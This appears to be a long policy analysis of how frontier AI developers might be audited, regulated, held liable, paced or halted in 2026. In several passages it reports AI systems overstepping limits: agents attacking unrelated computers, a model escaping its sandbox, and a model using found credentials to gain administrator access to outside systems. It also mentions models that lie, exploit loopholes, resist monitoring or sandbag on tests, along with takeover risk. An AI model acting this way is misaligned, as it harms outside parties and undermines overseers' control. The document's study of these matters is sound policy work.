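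Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level can reliably catch a company that lies, which is acceptable if the main danger is carelessness but much less so if developers have strong reasons to hide a problem. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Money shouldn't be the obstacle, since OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

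To keep auditors independent, the plan would require a cooling-off period, from AAL-2 upward, before they move to or from a company they audit. At AAL-3, the company could no longer pay them. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee company accountants. Audit findings would expire automatically when the company changed something they depended on.

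None of this gives an auditor the power to stop anything. Consequences have to come from whoever reads the report, such as a regulator, an insurer or a government department deciding which AI to buy.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord has four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine. First, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and make sure the models don't break into other people's systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and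 makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The Accord therefore promises independence but leaves the other requirements mostly open. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who examines it and how. It also creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signers did agree to meet regularly to write shared standards, and the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

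A board committee can order managers to stop a training run, but its members are the company's own directors. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on its platforms, goes further in that its rulings on individual cases bind Meta. It recruits its own members, although Meta still provides all its funding. A founding member of the Oversight Board, writing for Just Security, wants AI oversight bodies with binding authority, members whom the company doesn't choose, and money from an industry-wide fund.

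The signers disagree about how much the Accord settles. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks's view amounts to self-regulation with an audit. Under the Accord, a company could dismiss its auditor after a bad report without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a promise.

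### Thirty days with the government

Federal testers already see some models before the public does. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give a Commerce Department testing center early access to their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

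Trump's order of June 2, 2026 added a second process. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to TechTarget (2026).

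The timing of this arrangement is good because the testing comes before release. But thirty days is only long enough for something like an AAL-1 audit, and the order's test covers hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control. Because the test is classified, outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible.

The order also gives the testers no power to block a model. It rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, although some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs. Participation is officially voluntary, but TechTarget suggests that companies with government contracts may have to take part. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)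 reported. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system whose coverage remained unclear.

Government testers depend on politicians rather than on developers' fees. In the fall of 2026, officials at the Commerce Department center were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The center has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director.

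### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have the only binding American laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The laws define this as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage.

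California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours and a higher maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires an outside audit. They mainly give the public information, which helps outsiders notice when a developer breaks a commitment but doesn't let them check the developer's claims.

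Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. Auditors must get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer can stop auditors from taking notes or removing documents, but it must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

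The weak point is the standard that auditors apply. An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, but the law mostly requires the developer to write a framework and follow it, so a company with a lax framework could pass. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports a different objection from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, which said that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". A more precise public standard would do much to address both complaints.

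Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects a small pool of auditors at first, because accountants often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Yearly audits are slow as well. If AI time horizons keep growing at the pace METR measured, they will be about twelve times as long by the time the Illinois audit requirement begins. The law partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

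Illinois caps fines at the same amounts as New York. For the smallest company subject to the audit rule, a $3 million fine is about two days' revenue. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so an injured person can't sue under it. The bigger threat to a developer is probably the audit report, which could alarm customers and investors or help a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case.

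### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act would supply the power that the state laws lack. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026, and it is now before two House committees, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before deployment, and information about training and safety tests. The NSA would check whether the models pose serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

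Gottheimer says private testing organizations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The Great American AI Act, proposed by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require frontier developers to undergo audits by private outside auditors. The bill was still a discussion draft in late July, when Beier and MacCarthy supported its audit requirement and proposed adding a license in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026). Their plan comes closest to meeting all five requirements. Approved auditors would test each frontier model against standards from a neutral technical agency, and developers who seriously broke the rules would face civil and criminal penalties.

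None of these proposals is law. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its unfinished bills will lapse then, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The executive branch has shown it can stop a model without any of them. Beier and MacCarthy complain that the administration used its control over exports as a "kill switch" in a case involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This power was fast and effective, but no public standard governed its use. A developer can't prepare for a test that officials improvise, and an administration could use the same power against a company it dislikes.

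### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. The idea comes partly from banking, where American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners read internal reports and question managers, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices or remove its executives. An examiner who already knows the bank can notice within days a problem that a yearly audit might find months later.

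AI companies don't yet have an equivalent of bank examiners, who work for an agency that doesn't need a bank's permission to return. METR had almost comparable access during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, but it had no authority over the company, and Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism.

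Examiners with permanent access may come to adopt the views of the managers they work beside for years. Even a watchful examiner can fail if their agency is slow to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it.

### Liability and insurance

Liability can hold a developer accountable without help from anyone inside the company. If an AI system injures people, they can sue the developer, and a developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes will spend money to prevent it. Liability appeals to people who worry that regulators will write rules too early, and it gives developers a reason to use what they know about their own systems to prevent harm.

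The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability deters too little when the harm exceeds what the injurer can pay, or when the injurer is likely to escape a lawsuit. A catastrophe caused by AI could meet both conditions. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution would be worth $10 billion to society. But a company worth $1.4 trillion, the value that Basu reports for OpenAI's planned funding round, can lose at most that amount, so the precaution is worth only $1.4 billion to its owners. Even that figure is too high, because the company's shares would collapse before victims could collect. If the disaster killed everyone, the company would face no lawsuit at all.

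Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts impose punitive damages for near misses, cases in which an AI system does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. The company would pay for the disaster it risked as well as the damage it did, and it would pay before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or leave no court to hear the case. Such a case might look like the incident in the summer of 2026 when OpenAI agents attacked unrelated computers, if the computers' owners could show damage.

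The payment that would make up the shortfall is roughly

P = r(H − A) / n

where r is the chance of the catastrophe, H the harm it would do, A the company's assets, and n the chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. Take the $10 trillion disaster again, with a chance of one in 10,000, and suppose a near miss has a chance of one in ten. The punitive damages come to $8.6 billion, which a large developer could pay.

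Near-miss damages could help a great deal with disasters on the scale of a pandemic, but they can't fully price the risk of human extinction. At about $10 million a life, the American figure implied by Jones's numbers, 8.2 billion deaths would be a loss of $82 quadrillion. With the same chances, the developer would owe $82 trillion after a near miss, nearly sixty times OpenAI's reported value. A developer worth as much as OpenAI could pay in full only if the chance of extinction were below about one in 600,000, while people who worry about extinction usually have in mind risks of 1% or more.

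An $8.6 billion award would also face legal problems. If the near miss did $100 million of damage, the award would be 86 times that, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the actual damage would satisfy the Constitution. Judges would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. Tort law also requires an injury. In October 2026 federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a near miss as an event that never became an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). Many such events would have no victim who could sue.

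Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer can demand an audit before it offers a policy, charge more for dangerous work and refuse to cover the most dangerous projects. If the law requires a policy, that refusal stops the project, so insurance can add a check before harm occurs to the threat of paying for it afterward. Insurers are already seeking permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule on those requests quickly and to buy frontier AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks.

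Insurers can run out of money as well. A single flaw in a widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of customers on the same day, the kind of loss insurers find hardest to cover. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In 1957, Congress required reactor operators to carry insurance and capped their liability, which leaves the public bearing much of the risk beyond the cap.

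Amodei thinks liability is worth having but that governments must add regulation to it. This is sound, because liability can handle only harms that a company can survive and pay for. Those include most of the harms AI has caused so far. For larger harms, someone has to be able to act before they happen.

### Who can say no beforehand

Reviewers who can block a dangerous step have to judge harm that hasn't happened yet, so they will sometimes block safe steps and allow dangerous ones. A great deal depends on what happens when they are unsure or run out of time. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until regulators approve it, but a company planning a merger can usually go ahead if antitrust officials don't act before a deadline. Beier and MacCarthy would copy the merger system for AI, and the American AI Security Act has a similar rule.

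Automatic approval after a deadline protects developers from a slow bureaucracy, which is why it appeals to people who want rapid progress. But it also means that an understaffed agency approves any model it doesn't finish reviewing in time. If models become more capable and harder to test while the deadline stays at 60 days, more of them will be approved without a completed review. Requiring explicit approval would prevent this, but a shortage of reviewers would then delay safe models too.

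The other choice is which step needs approval. Nearly every proposal above puts the check at release. This makes sense for misuse, since most criminals can't use a model before then, but it does much less about loss of control, which could begin earlier, inside the company. The October guidance does address that earlier stage. It advises developers to assess the risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and to begin only when the organization's leadership is satisfied, National Law Review reports. This leaves the decision with the people under the most pressure to approve it.

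Letting an outsider make that decision would require something like the continuous access of AAL-3, where auditors review major training runs as they happen. Supporters of speed would also have to accept possible delays, because a company that needs permission to train its next model can go only as fast as it can produce evidence that the model will be safe. If nobody knows how to produce that evidence, the company has to wait.

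## The case for slowing the frontier without stopping it

Advocates of pacing think nobody can yet show that the next generation of frontier models will be safe, so they want companies to build it more slowly and use the time to find out whether it is. Training would go on, and customers would keep the models they already have.

### Why slow down now

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the 2023 pause letter made little sense because researchers then had no good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own and weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them to solve alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in worrying ways, and researchers can study that behavior directly. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly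 reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

They would have plenty to study. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, reports that in late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute logged 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic disclosed in its stock-listing prospectus that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings.

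Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI does more of the work of building AI. Then OpenAI agents attacked unrelated computers. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

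If a misaligned system can do more harm as it becomes more capable, developers have to make misalignment rarer just to keep the danger from growing, even if models don't become more hostile. They also have to detect misalignment, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* concedes that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

### The July letter

In late July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They argued that society may therefore need the option to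 slow down, but that competition discourages any one company or country from doing so alone.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet either, so people who thought a slowdown premature could sign it, and some did. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, said he didn't know whether or when slowing development might be necessary, but that having no plan for doing so would be negligent.

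The letter's first version had 1,224 signatures, and the total later passed 1,300. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to an early count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of employees at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The percentages are rough because the headcounts came from LinkedIn. Most employees hadn't signed, but senior researchers were much more likely to have signed.

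Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide ban, called the letter too soft. He doubts that security measures or oversight could restrain machines that improve themselves. He also complains that "emerging risks" lets the public think of hacked companies while the signers are thinking of human extinction. Thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous and thinks it had to be, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer names. That seems right, so although the signatures are good evidence that people inside the companies want a way to slow AI development, they are almost no evidence of when those people would use it.

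On September 4, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to start working together at once (New York State Assembly, 2026). They described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's steps and principles

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators to check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei would still keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps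 to pace AI development*.

The three steps can happen in any order, but the second and third would be hard to sustain without the first. A company that slows down because its rival has promised to do the same needs some way of knowing whether the rival has kept its promise.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a law built on five principles. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic has already taken some steps of its own.

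| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Assessments before more powerful training runs, with sign-off from a senior safety officer |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training | Voluntary testing by a federal center that can't block a model |
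| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access, on the model of bank examiners | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build the next one | A wait of 14 days, with safety and security work exempt |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that a company can pass only with matching gains in safety and security | A delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, and a hold on general release of new frontier models |

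Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. He describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, so the company could drop them, but the 14-day wait could also get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment and security, and more than 100 others are following.

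The waiting period is the most original part of the plan. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. Even if training a model took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. People could use the wait to study each model before it helped design its successor.

However, the wait limits only how often AI can improve the next model, and a single improvement could still be very large. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, calls the waiting periods too short and says nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. His criticism is fair when applied to the waiting period alone. The capability thresholds would have to catch the large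 jumps, and they will work only if companies agree on how to measure capability.

Anthropic's own delay of six weeks is about a ninth of the extra year that Amodei thought would make a great difference in his September essay. But he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### OpenAI's position

Pachocki has written that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, quotes the phrase in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), which sets out the company's policy. Lehane asks Congress for mandatory safety rules covering the few companies at the frontier, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. If developers can't meet a safety standard without slowing capability growth, he writes, safety should take priority.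 OpenAI also says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's latest position on the day Amodei's second essay appeared. One of its two principles adopts Pachocki's plan for successive capability limits. The test at the first limit would assess monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

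Under the other principle, OpenAI wants limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if researchers align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Unlike most arguments for pacing, this one doesn't imply that developers can speed up again once they have solved alignment.

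Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies large gaps in the November plan. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They also give governments no specific role, although Lehane had asked for mandatory rules in September. Unlike Amodei, who relies on law, they rely on agreement between companies.

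The proposed measure of capability also has problems. OpenAI would rely mainly on perplexity, the prediction score it published in November, along with other tests. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay under a perplexity limit and keep making its models more capable after pretraining, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them on its private code.

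*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The company also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position and it didn't know whether its rivals were being as careful.

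Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Neither company had specified a maximum pace, so nobody could show that the releases broke a promise.

### Slowing only past a threshold

The Institute for Progress treats pacing as a conditional plan. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have a reason to move chips and staff from that research to applying existing AI and to defense. Applying existing AI means serving more customers or building specialized tools like AlphaFold. Defense includes making models safer and protecting society against biological and cyber attacks.

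A company could earn money from much of this work, so crossing a threshold wouldn't leave its data centers idle. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The institute mainly wants to avoid weekly or daily jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos.

Thresholds also allow a compromise between people who disagree about how much automated research will speed up AI progress. People who doubt the speedup will be large should expect companies never to reach a high threshold, so they lose little by accepting one, while people who expect an explosion get a rule that slows development once it starts.

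The difficulty is setting the threshold early enough. If a dangerous ability doubles every D months and the threshold is a fraction f of the dangerous level, the warning time is

W = D × log₂(1/f)

METR's current estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a threshold set at half the dangerous level gives 3.6 months of warning, and one set at a quarter gives a little over seven. Congress can easily take longer than that to pass a law, so most of the preparation has to happen before the threshold is crossed. The institute wants Congress to give the Commerce Department's testing center at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget. It also proposes building a data center where outsiders could verify what the computers were doing.

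### Four ways to set the pace

The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, written the week after the July letter, sets out four options for the federal government. It presents its numbers as examples and the whole plan as tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use all their compute to answer requests from outside customers, which would leave none for training. Inspectors would need to see what the chips were running and confirm that the requests came from outside. Companies could still generate training data for later use, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run. The group regards this option as a stopgap until a rule that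 allows training is ready.

Compute floors would allow some training to continue. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it published. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. Auditors would check that the customers were genuine and that the company wasn't training on their data or buying AI-generated data from outsiders.

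The publication rule is a clever way to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. An auditor doesn't need to classify each project, because a company that used its safety allocation for capabilities research would do all the work and then have to share the results with its competitors. But some useful safety experiments involve secret production code, which companies won't want to publish. AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve exceptions and start with a floor of about 5%, raising it once the system worked.

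However, percentages don't limit the total amount of research. Suppose a company now spends half its compute on capabilities research. The floors would cut that to 5%, or effectively 10% if safety work produces as much incidental progress as the group assumes. Even after that fivefold reduction, capabilities research would return to its old level in about two years and four months if the company's total compute doubled every year. The plan allows for this by having the government measure capabilities and adjust the floors. Auditors would need access to internal models and would need to watch for companies that trained models to do badly on the tests.

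A third option is to let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Inspectors would have to look at what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as helping with AI research. This sounds harder than checking who a customer is, though AI Futures Project thinks it would be feasible with practice.

On METR's current trend, if researchers use a model that lags the newest by L months, the newest model's time horizon is 2^(L/3.6) times as long as theirs. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, it is about 9% longer. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it is roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as long, and with a nine-month wait, it is 5.7 times as long. At nine months, if the newest model could handle 27-hour tasks, the researchers' model could handle tasks of about five hours.

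The lag has some advantages. It slows progress most when AI is improving fastest, and someone who doubts that self-improvement will amount to much should expect it to have little downside. The public would usually get a model before its developer could use it for research. It would also be nine months before a misaligned model could sabotage that research or shape its successor to serve its own aims. The group recommends choosing either the lag or the compute floors.

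The fourth option, which the group considers best in principle, limits risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates and require each company to keep its risk below a ceiling, such as 1% a month. The assessors would need to see almost everything, including training plans, monitoring, security and who has the authority to shut down a misbehaving model. A company could meet the ceiling by using safer methods instead of going slower, so it would slow down no more than safety required.

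One percent a month is an enormous risk. AI Futures Project compares it with the American aviation standard, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly over a month, the AI ceiling is about 14,000 times as high, for a far worse outcome. The group defends it with an example in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that the ceiling could reduce this to around 40% without losing the lead to China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would produce a total risk of

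1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

This calculation leaves out the effect of slowing down. If slowing down stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60%. Holding the total to 40% would require each company to keep its risk below 0.57% a month. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a cap on total risk as well, because otherwise the risk from the extra months can cancel the benefit of going slowly.

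Nobody currently makes such estimates reliably. The group notes that METR's reports give no numerical estimate of the risk, and that companies would lobby the assessors. Two of its researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, have since argued that judging models case by case is doomed, because scientists don't know how to determine a model's future dangers. They warn that companies could then proceed dangerously with official approval. Until assessors can show that their estimates are reliable, the floors and the lag look like better rules, because inspectors can check compliance against records.

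The authors agreed that aggressive pacing should start by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. When they wrote, their median forecasts for this automation ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to start aggressive pacing immediately, but all wanted a moderate trial right away.

These proposals partly answer the complaint that pacing is too vague to support or oppose. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sympathizes with the idea but argues that nobody knows what it means in practice, so supporters can claim benefits that no real policy would deliver. The complaint is still partly right, since "pacing" covers both a two-week wait and a ban on all frontier training. Leicht expects governments to try some form of pacing anyway, and fears they will choose a bad one unless someone works out a better one first.

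### Whose interests pacing serves

Anthropic had already confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing when Amodei published the September essay, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The company went public on November 19, raising $81.3 billion, and the second essay followed eleven days later. One critic accused Anthropic of missing its training schedule, presenting the delay as moral restraint, and then asking the government to make its competitors wait too.

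The timing gives investors a reason to be suspicious, but Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay in its prospectus in late October and said it was meant to protect the model from theft. So Amodei did not invent a safety reason a month later. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google also signed the July letter, which would be odd if pacing were merely a scheme to help Anthropic.

Anthropic's lobbying is a more serious problem. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models except when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now recommends nearly the opposite, and has promised to make passing the five principles a top priority. Bullock suggests an easy test of that promise, which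 is to write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

David Sacks raises a different objection, that someone who believes frontier AI could end humanity should not be running Anthropic. Amodei replies that a careful company at the frontier pulls its rivals toward safer practice, in a "race to the top."

Even if Anthropic gains no advantage over its current rivals, all of these companies might gain one over newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that companies with many lawyers will write the rules and then shut others out. Amodei and OpenAI would exempt startups and small developers far from the frontier, which protects most of them. The exemption doesn't help a newcomer that gets close enough to compete and suddenly has to pay for assessors and auditors and wait for months. But a waiting period also hurts the leader,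 because a rival a few months behind can use it to catch up.

Le Pogam also asks who will restrain the regulator. The answer depends on the rule the government adopts. AI Futures Project points out that compute floors apply equally to every frontier company and that auditors can check compliance against records, so officials would find it hard to punish one company they disliked. A risk ceiling depends on judgment, which gives officials much more room for abuse.

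### Who could enforce it

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI developers that they may soon have to slow down but that none can risk doing it alone. They could agree on a common pace, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, named antitrust as one of the difficulties, and it is probably one reason Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support.

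Fortune (2026) reports that the government's export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Those interventions controlled who could use a finished model, whereas pacing would require control over training and internal research. The order Trump signed in June rules out mandatory licensing.

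The AI Futures Project claims that the government could require companies to pace development now, with almost no preparation. This seems too confident about the law. The group concedes elsewhere that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and that creating an agency able to compel audits may require a new statute. In the meantime, each company can slow down by itself or help write voluntary standards, which Amodei wants alongside legislation.

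A statute would still need rules that companies can't satisfy with paperwork alone. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's principles but doubts that they would constrain companies in practice. Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy for its own decisions. A company that wanted to mislead regulators could likewise keep two versions of its risk assessments, and an auditor who saw only the official one might not notice.

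### Slowing down to go faster

Rao makes an accelerationist case for pacing, arguing that a smoother path is a faster one. This argument doesn't depend on fear of extinction. Pacing might avoid the kind of backlash the Institute for Progress describes, in which politicians without a prepared plan might respond to a serious accident with a crude measure such as a ban on AI data centers. Such a ban would delay medical research and ordinary business software along with dangerous work at the frontier.

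Suppose pacing delays progress by three months and an accident would lead to a two-year ban. Pacing then saves time on average if it lowers the chance of the ban by more than 12.5 percentage points. If the ban would last only six months, pacing would have to lower its chance by more than 50 percentage points.

Safety failures have already delayed developers. OpenAI stopped frontier training efforts after its model escaped, and it could have kept working if it had prevented the escape. But one company's pause is much shorter than a national ban, and nobody has good evidence on how likely a ban is or how much pacing would reduce the chance of one. An accelerationist who expects few accidents, or a quick recovery from them, can reasonably reject Rao's bargain.

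## The case for stopping

Pacing works only if somebody can tell when the next step is safe. Advocates of a halt think nobody can tell this for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every kind of mental work. Some would keep a ban in place for decades if it takes that long to find out.

The most complete version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a halt and draft a treaty to bring it about.

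### Why stop before the danger appears

The argument begins with the claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. A model's behavior comes from billions or trillions of numbers set during training, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. Scher and colleagues point out that developers haven't solved even much easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden answers, and models lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

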